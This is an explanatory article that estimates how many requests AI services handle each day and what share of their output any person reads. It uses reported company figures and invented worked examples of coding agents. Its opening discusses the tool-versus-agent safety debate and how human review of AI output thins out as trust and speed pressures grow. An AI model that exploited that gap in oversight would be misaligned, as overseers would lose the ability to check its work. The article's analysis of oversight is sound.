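# How Many Requests AI Services Handle Each Day, and How Few of Their Outputs Any Person Reads

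## What counts as a request, an output and a reading?

AI services such as chatbots, search assistants and coding tools take a request and return text, computer code or a change to a file or website. The largest services handle billions of requests a day. Their operators publish a good deal about how much they process, but none publishes what fraction of the output a person reads. Estimating that fraction requires defining "request", "output" and "read", because each has more than one meaning, and the choice of meanings can change the answer for a single piece of work a hundredfold.

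Interest in the question comes partly from an old argument about AI safety. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 critique of a group concerned with the dangers of very powerful AI, Karnofsky distinguished "tool" AI from "agent" AI. Both calculate which action would best serve some aim, but an agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the calculation to a person in a readable form. His main example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can then change the settings to see another. He thought that even extremely capable AI could run this way, and far more safely than an agent could.

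Much of the safety of route-planning software comes from the driver, who looks at the route before driving it. If the same software is connected to a self-driving car, it becomes the planning part of an agent, even though it produces the same routes.

AI that acts only when a person asks offers less reassurance than it may seem to, because asking for an output doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it. Much current software does roughly wait to be asked. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) describes present-day agents as mostly reactive, with a developer formulating the task. But one request can produce outputs long after it is made. A manager who sets up a daily digest of customer complaints in March has, in a sense, asked for every digest that arrives in November, including the ones she never opens.

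Gwern, a writer on AI and statistics, raised a related objection to Karnofsky in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that a person who checks each result will still miss things, and that the more people use and trust a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them. He also argued that speed gives owners a continuing reason to remove human overseers. If a human accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the software can make the whole system more than twice as fast. These arguments give reasons to expect less human checking, but they don't establish how much people still read.

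Some newer proposals depend less on people reading the outputs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that its designers deliberately give no goals and few means of acting. A follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), lets ordinary program code around the predictor act, provided the code is explicit and people audit it. This proposal depends on the predictor's honesty and the audit, so a person need not read every answer. Evidence that people read little would therefore weaken Karnofsky's argument much more than this proposal.

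### Messages, calls and tokens

A user message is one prompt that a person types or speaks to an AI service, and it is the unit counted in phrases like "prompts per day". Programmers also use the word "user" in a different sense. Their software sends requests to a model through an API, an interface for other programs, and a popular format for these requests labels each part "system", "user" or "assistant". *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of prompts written into software, found that 64% had two parts, almost always a system part followed by a user part. Developers seem to treat the system part as fixed configuration and use the user part for whatever changes. A program can fill the user part with an invoice or a database row, so the API can receive a "user" message that no person wrote.

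Counts of web requests can also include more than the messages people send. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), a study of household browsing records, found that sending one message in ChatGPT's web application triggered exactly one request to the address that handles conversations. But the study's household figures for messaging include preparatory requests as well as sent messages.

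A model call is one run of a model on one input. A plain chat message may need only one call, while an agent needs many. Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model generates a request for a tool, such as a file search or a test run. The surrounding software runs the tool and feeds the result into the next call, and the loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it. Willison decided not to add that a user sets the goal, since one model can now set the goal for another. There may therefore be several other model calls between a person's message and the call that does the work.

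The AI company often can't see those layers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it has no reliable way to group independent API requests into sessions of agent activity, so it can count the calls exactly without knowing how many human errands they belong to.

Tokens are the units of text that a model handles. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts one token at about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. Processed tokens include all those that go into the model or come out of it, while generated tokens are only those that come out. Some generated tokens are reasoning tokens, which the model produces while working towards its answer. The service often hides these or shows only a summary of them. In a sample response in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 generated tokens are reasoning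 tokens. An older OpenAI interface can also generate several candidate answers and return only some of them, so a finished answer may not even reach the customer's software.

### Who reads, and how much

An output's reader may be the requester, the person whose message or standing instruction led to it. The reader may also be a reviewer, someone else who reads the output to check it, either at the organisation using the AI or at the company supplying it. Some outputs have no reader, as when one program passes an output to another.

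Automated screening, in which software checks prompts or outputs for misuse or error, adds a reader only if it brings a case to a person's attention. Under zero data retention, the AI company keeps no copy of a customer's prompts and outputs after processing, so its staff can't read them later, but the customer's staff still can. Anthropic says of its own measurements that people may later review the work of an agent that looks autonomous from the API, and that the company can't observe this review.

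A person may read all of an output, part of it, or none of it even though the service displayed it on their screen. Display is the easiest for a company to record, but it is weak evidence of reading because people sometimes scroll past long answers. The read share is the fraction of outputs that at least one person reads at least in part. It means little without a stated unit, which could be messages, calls or tokens.

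A person can read every word of an output without checking whether it is correct. *Never the Number* (2026), which concerns AI systems that supply figures to organisations, describes "a reader who acts on the answer without auditing it" and lists ward-level clinical summaries and financial reporting among the likely settings. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, collect evidence that people take a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy, and that those who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying close attention to what they approve. A basic chatbot returns one output for each query, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent produces intermediate steps faster than its user can meaningfully review them.

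The stage at which a person reviews the work also matters. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, objects to treating "human in the loop" as a yes-or-no safeguard. A person who approves only a general plan cannot catch a wrong value in a later command, but if they are shown every command, they may miss the single important one among hundreds.

People can also check an output without reading it. A programmer who runs the repaired program and sees that it works has tested it, perhaps quite well, without reading the code. So the read share is an upper limit on the share of outputs that people check by reading, and it doesn't measure what they check in other ways.

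### An invented example: fixing a bug

In an example with invented numbers, a person asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent makes 40 model calls and processes a million tokens, 30,000 of which it generates. It finishes by showing a 200-word summary, which the person reads. At three quarters of a word per token, the summary is about 267 tokens.

The share of output that was read depends on the unit counted. Per user message it is 100%, because there was one message and the person read part of the response. Per call it is 2.5%, because only the last of the 40 calls produced text that the person read. Per generated token it is about 0.9%, because the person read 267 of the 30,000 tokens.

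Small changes in what people read affect the three shares very differently:

| What people read | Per message | Per call | Per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole summary | 100% | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| Only the first 30 words of the summary | 100% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| The summary and ten 30-word progress notes, each from a different call | 100% | 27.5% | 2.2% |
| The summary, plus 600 tokens of changed code from one other call, which a colleague reviews | 100% | 5% | 2.9% |
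| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The share per message stays at 100% whether the person glances at one sentence or a colleague goes through the repair line by line, and it drops only when nobody looks at all. The share per call rises sharply when the person reads the progress notes, even though they total just 300 words.

Most of the million tokens processed for one bug are repeated text. Suppose the first call takes in 4,750 tokens of instructions and code, and each call adds 1,000 tokens to the record, 750 generated by the model and 250 returned by tools. If every call receives the whole record up to that point, the 40 calls take in a total of 970,000 tokens and generate 30,000. The final record is only about 44,500 tokens. Dividing what the person read by all processed tokens would give 0.03%, but that figure mostly reflects how often the software sent the same text back to the model. Generated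 tokens are a better denominator for measuring how much of the output people read.

Real agents work like this. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on eight models 500 real software bugs to fix without human intervention. The software included the full history in every round, and most of the tokens were input. One run they traced in detail took 31 rounds, beginning with a plan and ending with a summary of the fix.

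The repetition can be much heavier than in the invented case. *TokenCast* (2026), a study of forecasting token use, follows an agent answering a question about a long document. The model generated its answer in the first call, but the agent failed to save it because a file of that name already existed. Fixing this took five more calls, each with about 130,000 tokens of input. Of the 787,465 tokens in the run, the model generated 2,319, or 0.3%, compared with 3% in the invented bug fix.

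Which share to use depends on the question. The share per message is suited to finding out whether people look at what they asked for. The share per call is better for overseeing an agent's actions, because the agent chooses a command or edits a file in an individual call. The share per generated token is suited to measuring the volume of unread text, but it weights every token equally, even though a ten-token command can delete a folder and 5,000 tokens of reasoning may change nothing.

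Someone who reads only a small share of the tokens isn't necessarily careless. The 30,000 tokens in the example come to about 22,500 words, which would take roughly an hour and a half to read, and a competent programmer might have fixed the bug by hand in less time.

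## How many requests and tokens do the major services report?

OpenAI and Google publish the most about how much their AI services handle, but they report different units. OpenAI has given daily counts of ChatGPT messages and gives a token rate for its API. Google gives a monthly token total for its products and a separate rate for its API, but its chief executive's remarks to investors in April and July 2026 contain no count of messages. None of these announcements includes the number of model calls. Many of the figures come from conference speeches, funding news and investor calls, where a company can choose which numbers to report and when to stop reporting them.

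### ChatGPT messages up to mid-2025

ChatGPT users were sending about 1 billion messages a day by December 2024. David Deming, an economist who worked on the main study of ChatGPT's use, has written that the service reached that level slightly earlier, less than two years after its release in November 2022 (Harvard, 2025).

In July 2025 Axios reported that ChatGPT was receiving more than 2.5 billion prompts a day. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT now handles 2.5 billion prompts a day* repeats the Axios figures, including about 330 million daily prompts, or 13%, from the United States. TechRound reports that an OpenAI spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, confirmed the numbers to The Verge. TechRound's total of more than 912 billion prompts a year is just the daily figure multiplied by 365.

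*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI, Harvard and Duke, gives a more careful count. It covers the period from ChatGPT's launch to July 2025. According to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document* (2025), a summary of the study, ChatGPT averaged 451 million messages a day during a week near the end of June 2024 and 2.627 billion a day during a week near the end of June 2025, an almost sixfold increase.

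Feedough, a site that collects company statistics, gives a slightly later figure of 3 billion messages a day "across all products" in August 2025. This figure is second-hand and hard to trace. It may also cover more than the study, which includes only consumer accounts.

### What the 2025 study sampled

The study's daily totals are counts, but its findings about what people use ChatGPT for come from a sample. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts the sample at 1.5 million conversations, while *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a news summary, puts it at 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations. The sample excludes business accounts, people under 18 and anyone using ChatGPT without logging in.

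Software sorted the messages, so the researchers never read them. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* describes the steps for a later dataset that uses the same categories. A language model first removes names and other identifying details, and the company separates the text from the user's account. A second model then labels each message, for example as work or non-work. It receives up to ten earlier messages for context, and no more than the first 5,000 characters of any message. To check the labels, the researchers compared them with human judgements on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had agreed to share.

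These labels describe what people ask for and don't show whether anyone read the answer. The study's message count can help estimate the share of answers that people read, but the study doesn't measure that share.

The researchers' sampling method also affects the percentages. They chose conversations at random and took one message from each, so a long conversation counts no more than a short one. If half of all conversations contained one message and the other half contained nine, the long conversations would hold 90% of the messages but supply only 50% of the sample. OpenAI's later dataset samples messages directly, which the company says changes some of the reported shares.

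Non-work messages rose from 53% of the total to about 73% between June 2024 and mid-2025. Applying those shares to the daily totals gives an eightfold rise in non-work messages, from roughly 240 million a day to 1.9 billion, while work messages more than tripled, from about 210 million to 710 million. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations. Programming was a small part of ChatGPT's consumer use, though it is the main use of coding agents, which the study doesn't cover.

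### Estimating ChatGPT messages in late 2026

OpenAI released more data on ChatGPT in June, August and October 2026, but none of the three releases gives a daily message total. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows how use changes with the age of an account. *From asking to doing* (2026) compares countries by rank and by the mix of messages. *Signals individual data* (2026) has data up to September 2026, also as percentages and rankings. OpenAI almost certainly knows the total, since the method page for this series describes weighting the sample to match overall message volume.

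The company does keep announcing how many people use ChatGPT each week:

- over 700 million in July 2025
- over 800 million in October 2025, according to OpenAI (2025)
- more than 900 million in March 2026, according to OpenAI (2026), in the announcement of a funding round
- over 1.2 billion in September 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese report from OpenAI's developer conference

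In mid-2025, 700 million weekly users sent 2.5 billion messages a day, an average of about 3.6 a day each, or 25 a week. If that rate held, 1.2 billion weekly users would now send about 4.3 billion messages a day, or nearly 50,000 a second. This is a rough extrapolation, and OpenAI has not reported any such number.

The result depends on which mid-2025 count it starts from. The study's 2.627 billion gives 4.5 billion a day, and Feedough's 3 billion gives 5.1 billion.

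It depends more on whether the average user still sends as many messages as in 2025. OpenAI's June 2026 data allow a partial test. The company sampled 0.1% of users who had opened accounts between October 2025 and May 2026, and compared how many messages each had sent in the latest 28 days and in their first 28 days. Six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start.

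The average also depends on how many users are new, so that does not necessarily mean 4.3 billion is too low. Suppose new users send one unit of messages and established users, who have used the service for six months, send 1.5. If established users went from half of all users to three quarters, the average would rise 10%, from 1.25 units to 1.375, and the estimate would rise to 4.7 billion. If they fell from three quarters to half, the estimate would drop to 3.9 billion. Even a complete change from new users to established ones would raise it only to 6.4 billion, and the reverse would lower it only to 2.9 billion.

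The recent growth in users makes a big upward correction less likely. CTV News carried an AFP report on 31 July 2026 that OpenAI had passed 1 billion active users across ChatGPT, its coding product Codex and its workplace product ChatGPT Work. Two months later, the company announced 1.2 billion for ChatGPT alone. Some of the increase may come from rounding, but it probably includes many new users.

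The June data show how much a person's use grows from its starting level but not what that level is, so they can't rule out a change that affects everybody. If new users in 2026 send half as many messages as new users did in 2025, the 50% growth would look the same. So the index is compatible with 4.3 billion but doesn't confirm it.

OpenAI's August release classifies 7.8% of messages as multimedia, which includes making and analysing images. Based on the 4.3 billion estimate, that is about a third of a billion messages a day, and the main output of many of them is a picture.

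The estimate also leaves out most work by agents. ChatGPT Work and Codex together had more than 35 million weekly users in September, according to IT之家, or about 3% of ChatGPT's number. Some of OpenAI's newer products produce a lot of output from few messages. 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese record of the September conference, lists an always-on personal agent, automations triggered by events, and Codex tasks that continue after the user closes the laptop. As people take up such products, message counts will become a worse measure of output.

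Other chat services add to the total, but probably don't make it several times larger. OpenAI said in its March 2026 announcement that people spend four times as much time on ChatGPT as on the next largest AI app, and also four times as much as on all others combined. Both claims can be true only if "all others" excludes the runner-up or if the rivals beyond it are tiny. The rest of the market would then have between a quarter and a half as much use as ChatGPT. If messages were proportional to time, chat apps together would handle roughly 5.4 to 6.4 billion messages a day. That is a large assumption, and the comparison comes from a company describing its own lead to investors. It also probably leaves out AI answers inside search engines and messaging apps.

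### OpenAI's API

OpenAI reports how many tokens per minute it processes for software that uses its models. The rate grew more than two and a half times in just under six months, from 6 billion in October 2025 to more than 15 billion by 31 March 2026.

At the October 2025 conference, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the 6 billion with the rate in 2023. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, recorded the earlier rate as 200 million. A transcript on Coconote puts it at about 300 million, but it also says "800 people" use ChatGPT every week, so it isn't a perfect record either. The rate grew between twentyfold and thirtyfold over those two years.

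If the 15 billion is an average over the whole day, it comes to about 22 trillion tokens a day. OpenAI doesn't state whether these rates are averages or busy-hour readings. If they are busy-hour readings, the daily figure is too high.

### Google's tokens

Google's reported monthly token total has grown about 330-fold in two years. It was 9.7 trillion in spring 2024, 480 trillion in May 2025 and 980 trillion by July 2025. Pichai (2025) reported 1.3 quadrillion (1,300 trillion) that October, and in May 2026 Google reported 3.2 quadrillion, or about 107 trillion a day.

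The total doubled in the two months to July 2025, then grew about 10% a month until October. Over the next seven months, growth averaged about 14% a month.

Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company Alphabet, also reports how many tokens customers process through the API. The rate was 7 billion a minute in October 2025, and Pichai's *Q4 earnings call* gave 10 billion the next quarter. Pichai's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) said it had passed 16 billion in April. Google reported 19 billion later that spring, and Pichai's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) gives about 22 billion for July. Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) puts the rate at nearly 32 billion by October 2026. That is more than four times the rate a year earlier.

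OpenAI's and Google's APIs handled similar volumes when both companies reported at about the same time. In October 2025, OpenAI's handled 6 billion tokens a minute and Google's handled 7 billion. In spring 2026, the figures were 15 billion and 16 billion. Google's October 2026 figure is about twice OpenAI's March 2026 figure, but seven months of growth could account for most of the difference. If OpenAI's API has grown as fast as Google's since the spring, it now handles around 30 billion tokens a minute, but that is a guess.

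Google's API rate covers only Google's own models. It excludes what Google's machines process for customers who use other companies' models through its cloud business. The rate also excludes demand that Google couldn't meet. Pichai told investors in July that the company was still short of computing capacity.

In April, Pichai said that 330 Google Cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the past year, and that 35 had reached 10 trillion. Together, the 330 must have processed at least 645 trillion tokens. By July, nearly 500 customers had passed a trillion.

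A trillion tokens a year is about 1.9 million a minute. For a company with 100,000 employees, it is about 27,000 tokens per employee per day, and agents easily use that many. At a million tokens per fix, as in the invented bug fix, a trillion tokens would cover a million fixes.

Google reports user counts for its consumer products. In July 2026, its Gemini chat app had 950 million monthly users, and AI Mode, the chat-like version of its search engine, had more than a billion. These monthly numbers aren't comparable with ChatGPT's weekly ones, because someone who opens an app once in July counts as a monthly user for July but as a weekly user in only one week of the month.

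### Microsoft, ByteDance and others

Figures from other companies are patchier, and some of the best known are already old. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in April 2025 that the company had processed more than 100 trillion tokens in the previous quarter, including 50 trillion in March. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reported that its Doubao models were processing 16.4 trillion tokens a day in May 2025, about the same as Google's total daily rate that month. China's National Data Administration put the country's use at more than 30 trillion tokens a day by the end of June 2025, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024.

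Anthropic's Economic Index studies, like OpenAI's 2026 data, describe the mix of tasks people bring to the company's models but not the total volume. The estimate of 4.3 billion messages therefore excludes Claude.

The table lists the main reported volumes. The last column gives token figures as daily amounts, assuming that months have 30 days and that per-minute rates are averages over the whole day.

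| Service | Date | Reported volume | Source | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer plans | June 2024 | 451 million messages a day | Chatterji and colleagues | not reported |
| ChatGPT | December 2024 | about 1 billion messages a day | OpenAI | not reported |
| ChatGPT, consumer plans | June 2025 | 2.627 billion messages a day | Chatterji and colleagues | not reported |
| ChatGPT | July 2025 | over 2.5 billion prompts a day | OpenAI, through Axios | not reported |
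| OpenAI API | October 2025 | 6 billion tokens a minute | OpenAI | 8.6 trillion |
| OpenAI API | March 2026 | over 15 billion tokens a minute | OpenAI | 22 trillion |
| Google, all products | spring 2024 | 9.7 trillion tokens a month | Google | 0.3 trillion |
| Google, all products | May 2025 | 480 trillion tokens a month | Google | 16 trillion |
| Google, all products | July 2025 | 980 trillion tokens a month | Google | 33 trillion |
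| Google, all products | October 2025 | 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month | Pichai | 43 trillion |
| Google, all products | May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month | Google | 107 trillion |
| Google API | October 2025 | 7 billion tokens a minute | Pichai | 10 trillion |
| Google API | April 2026 | over 16 billion tokens a minute | Pichai | 23 trillion |
| Google API | July 2026 | about 22 billion tokens a minute | Pichai | 32 trillion |
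| Google API | October 2026 | nearly 32 billion tokens a minute | Rijo | 46 trillion |
| Microsoft | January to March 2025 | over 100 trillion tokens in the quarter | Nadella | 1.1 trillion |
| ByteDance's Doubao | May 2025 | 16.4 trillion tokens a day | ByteDance | 16.4 trillion |
| China, all services | June 2025 | over 30 trillion tokens a day | National Data Administration | 30 trillion |

### Why the figures cannot be added

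Adding up the last column would count some tokens twice. Google said in May 2025 that its monthly total covered both its products and its APIs, so the total already includes the API traffic. In October 2025 the API handled 7 billion tokens a minute, or about 300 trillion a month, which was 23% of Google's monthly total of 1.3 quadrillion. In spring 2026 it handled 19 billion a minute, about 26% of the total. China's national total presumably also includes the tokens that ByteDance reports separately.

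Overlaps between companies are harder to remove. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, and it is unclear from either company's headline figure who counts that traffic. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to models from many companies, also publishes token counts, but the company that runs the model may already have counted the same tokens. A person who uses ChatGPT at home, Gemini on a phone and a chatbot built on either company's API at work can also appear in several user totals.

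The figures are also hard to compare because they come from different dates. Google's total more than doubled between October 2025 and May 2026, so comparing one company's 2025 figure with another's 2026 figure can introduce a bigger error than any rounding. The headline figures also don't show what share of the processed tokens the models generated.

The companies don't publish enough information to convert between messages and tokens. OpenAI reports messages for ChatGPT but no tokens, and tokens for its API but no requests. An outsider therefore can't work out how many tokens an average ChatGPT message uses, or how many requests make up the 15 billion tokens a minute.

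## What are the totals made of?

A token total such as Google's combines several kinds of text, and most of it is not meant for a reader:

- new input, such as a question, an uploaded contract or the results of a web search
- repeated input, which the software sends again with each model call
- reasoning tokens
- the answer, along with any code or commands that an agent passes to its tools

The user usually sees only the answer.

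### Why processed tokens grow faster than generated tokens

Chat software re-sends earlier text, as agents do, because a language model keeps no record of earlier calls. In a hypothetical chat with ten 50-token questions and ten 300-token answers, the first call takes in 50 tokens and the tenth takes in 3,200. Together the ten calls take in 16,250 tokens and generate 3,000, although the whole transcript is 3,500 tokens long.

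Agents make more calls, and their tools add more text between calls. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), a study of several agent applications, describes input growing with the square of the number of turns. The invented bug fix follows this pattern, since each call adds 1,000 tokens to the record. After *n* calls, the model has generated 750*n* tokens and processed 4,750*n* + 500*n*(*n* − 1) input tokens.

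| Calls | Tokens taken in | Tokens generated | Generated share of all processed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,750 | 750 | 13.6% |
| 10 | 92,500 | 7,500 | 7.5% |
| 20 | 285,000 | 15,000 | 5% |
| 40 | 970,000 | 30,000 | 3% |
| 80 | 3,540,000 | 60,000 | 1.7% |

An agent that makes 80 calls instead of 40 generates twice as many tokens but processes 3.6 times as many. So if customers give their agents longer tasks, the number of tokens a company processes can rise much faster than the amount of new text.

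Small choices early in a task also increase the total. *Context Has a Price* (2026), a study of coding agents, points out that the customer pays for an added token again at every later turn. If the bug-fixing agent opens a 2,000-token file after its fifth call, each of the remaining 35 calls includes that file, which adds 70,000 tokens.

AI companies reduce the cost of this repetition by caching, which means storing the results of processing a piece of text and reusing them when the same text comes back. Bai and colleagues explain that cached input is the cheapest kind of token and output the most expensive, because the model generates output one token at a time. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) reports that cached input costs about a tenth as much as new input at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Output typically costs four to eight times as much as input, according to *Network and Systems Performance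 Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025).

Of the million tokens in the bug fix, about 926,000 are repeated input, 44,000 are new input and 30,000 are output. If cached input costs a tenth as much as new input, and output costs five times as much as new input, then output accounts for 52% of the bill despite being only 3% of the tokens.

Caching works only when the beginning of the text stays the same from one call to the next. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* found that research agents and other applications that keep rearranging their input could reuse at most 1% of it. Two services with the same token total may therefore do very different amounts of computing.

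### Measured ratios of input to output

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through the relay service OpenRouter up to November 2025. They had no access to the text, but could see how many tokens went into and came out of each request.

The average input grew from about 1,500 tokens per request in early 2024 to more than 6,000 in late 2025, while the average output grew from about 150 tokens to 400. Programming accounts for most of the growth in input. Requests about code often had more than 20,000 input tokens, while other kinds stayed short. The paper gives an average of about 5,400 tokens for input and output combined, which doesn't quite fit with 6,000 for input alone. Output is about 6% or 7% of the total on either figure.

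The ratio of input to output can be far higher for coding agents. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) compares two periods of agent use, one with Anthropic's Claude Opus in the cloud and one with GLM, a Chinese model, on local machines. In the Claude period, the average request had about 480,000 input tokens. Dividing total output by the number of requests implied by that average gives about 630 output tokens per request.

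| Traffic | Input tokens | Generated tokens | Generated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, average request, early 2024 | 1,500 | 150 | 9% |
| OpenRouter, average request, late 2025 | 6,000 | 400 | 6% |
| Coding agents, GLM period | 900 million | 5.06 million | 0.6% |
| Coding agents, Claude Opus period | 15.31 billion | 20.2 million | 0.13% |

The two periods produced similar amounts of code, but the Claude period used 17 times as many input tokens and four times as many output tokens. The paper attributes the extra output to long reasoning and to the agent rewriting whole files. Different software counted the tokens in each period, so the ratio of 17 may be somewhat off. The comparison is still a good reason not to treat processed tokens as a measure of work done.

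If Google's ratio of input to output matched OpenRouter's in late 2025, its 107 trillion tokens a day would include 6.7 trillion generated tokens. At the ratio from the Claude period, they would include 0.14 trillion. Neither ratio is likely to be right for Google, whose traffic includes both quick searches and long agent tasks. But the two results differ almost fiftyfold, so an outsider can infer very little from the total alone about how much text Google's models write.

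### Reasoning that users don't see

Reasoning models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from almost none in early 2025 to more than half by late that year. That share includes every token a reasoning model handles, including the input. Aubakirova and colleagues count reasoning tokens as part of the output, which was only about 6% of all tokens, so reasoning made up at most about 6% of the total.

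Reasoning may well have made up most of the output, though. They say outputs became longer mainly because of reasoning, and if it accounts for all the growth from 150 to 400 tokens, it makes up about 63% of an average output. The share is 86% in OpenAI's sample response, but that is a single example from a manual.

Reasoning is also common outside programming. In its June 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reports how often Claude users turn on extended thinking, a setting that makes the model reason for longer. They did so in 34% of work conversations that matched tasks from the best-paid third of occupations, and in 31% of those that matched tasks from the worst-paid third. These figures cover ordinary chat and Cowork, an agent product for general tasks.

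When a service hides a model's reasoning, it limits the share of generated tokens that users can read. If 63% of the output is reasoning, a user who reads every answer in full still reads only 37% of what the model generated. Showing a summary of the reasoning barely changes this. Someone who reads a 100-token summary of 1,000 tokens of reasoning reads a tenth as much text and doesn't see any of the original reasoning.

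### Does Google's total measure use or computing?

Google announced in October 2025 that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month. *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, argues that the figure is mostly for show, because it mainly reflects computing effort and is a poor measure of how much people use Google's products or benefit from them. The article suggests that reasoning models are the main reason the total is so large. It cites an analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the previous version. It adds that the total probably includes images, audio and video, which Google doesn't list separately.

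A small change in the mix of models could have a large effect on the total if the factor of 17 is right. For example, if all requests used the same number of tokens and 6.25% of them then moved to a model that used 17 times as many, the total would double without any extra requests. That could help explain why Google's total doubled in two months in mid-2025, since use of its products probably didn't double that quickly.

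OpenRouter's data suggest that the main cause was longer inputs, not reasoning. Between early 2024 and late 2025, the average request there grew by about 4,750 tokens, of which 4,500, or about 95%, were input. Reasoning probably matters more for Google's many short searches, but its coding agents presumably re-send text as other agents do.

A token total doesn't quite measure computing effort if it includes cached input. A service could double the number of tokens it processes by re-reading old text at a tenth of the usual price. In *I/O 2026*, Pichai (2026) announced a total of 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month but didn't specify whether it includes cached text.

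Pichai calls tokens "another great proxy" for the scale of adoption, and the Gemini app figures in his speech partly support this. In the year to May 2026, Google's token total grew 6.7 times, while daily requests in the app grew more than seven times. The app's monthly users went from 400 million to over 900 million, so the average user was making about three times as many requests as a year before.

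The two growth rates might match by coincidence, because the app is only one part of the total. Requests to Google's other products could have grown more slowly while the tokens per request went up. Even so, The Decoder's explanation fits the jump in mid-2025 better than it fits the following year. Customers also pay for some of the tokens, so somebody found that work worth buying, even if nobody read the result.

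### Where the requests come from

A request may come from a person in a chat window, a product feature that runs automatically, other software using an API, or an agent working on a task. These sources overlap because many agents use an API, as do many chatbots that companies build for their customers.

People send chat assistants billions of messages a day, and ChatGPT's share has probably fallen. Rijo reports figures from Comscore, a company that measures online audiences, for seven AI assistants in the United States. Between January and June 2026, ChatGPT's share of prompts fell from 70% to 50%, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. If the June split held worldwide, the estimate of 4.3 billion daily ChatGPT messages would imply about 8.6 billion for all seven assistants. That is well above the 5.4 to 6.4 billion that OpenAI's comparison of time spent suggests. Comscore didn't disclose the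 size of its panels or its margins of error, and other countries may differ from the United States.

Features that run without the user asking have an even larger audience. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026. Email and meeting software can also produce summaries unasked. Google also announced Daily Brief, an agent that goes through a user's inbox, calendar and tasks to prepare a morning digest. Pichai describes the digest as "built for skimming", so the company evidently doesn't expect people to read every word.

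Google gives no token count for these features, but they could easily be a large part of its total. If we guess that each AI Overviews user saw two summaries a day, and that each summary took 5,000 tokens of web pages and text, they would use 25 trillion tokens a day. The distinction between summaries people ask for and those they don't is also becoming less clear, because Google has since merged AI Overviews with its chat-like AI Mode. Pichai told investors in July 2026 that the two now form a single search experience.

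Software can call a model when nobody is waiting for the answer. In April 2026, Pichai said Gemini-powered workflows in BigQuery, Google's system for analysing large databases, had grown more than thirtyfold in a year. A company can use such a workflow to sort a million customer comments and look only at a chart of the results.

But much of the output from API requests is shown to a person. On OpenRouter, about half of the tokens that open-weight models handled went to roleplay, such as interactive stories and conversations with fictional characters. These models handled about a third of all OpenRouter tokens by late 2025, so roleplay on them made up roughly a sixth of the service's traffic. People presumably read most of the replies, since they use roleplay for the conversation itself.

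Programming grew much faster, from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% late in the year. The categories are rough because software assigned them using at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, for about 0.25% of requests. Aubakirova and colleagues also found that a growing share of tokens came from requests that ended with the model calling a tool. The output of those requests goes first to a program, although a person may be watching.

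Agents can also change the mix within weeks. Google's internal developer tools processed half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and more than three trillion by May. The May figure would be about 3% of Google's total, if the total includes internal use.

### How much of Claude's use is automated?

Anthropic sorts conversations into "automation", where a person hands over a task with little or no further input, and "augmentation", where the person works on the task with the model or learns from it. The June 2026 edition counts two patterns as automation: directives, such as "translate this document", and feedback loops, as when someone asks the model to edit an email and then to make it more casual.

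That edition doesn't give an overall automated share in its main text, so the most recent figures are for February 2026. PPC Land reports that augmentation made up 53% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, up from 52% in November 2025. Automation was therefore at most 47% in February.

Automation accounts for a higher share of use where software or agents send the requests. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77% of business use of its API followed automation patterns, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai. An earlier study of coding, reproduced in beSpacific's *Anthropic Economic Index*, found automation in 79% of conversations in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and in 49% on Claude.ai.

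The 77% may be out of date. According to Anthropic, automation was still dominant in the API data from November 2025, but PPC Land reports a sharp fall by February 2026 and attributes it to a change in how workflows are classified. Anthropic (2026) describes only a slight rise in augmentation over the same three months. The Decoder also reports that coding was moving from Claude.ai to the API, where Claude Code made up a growing share of traffic, so some API requests that look automated come from programmers working at a keyboard.

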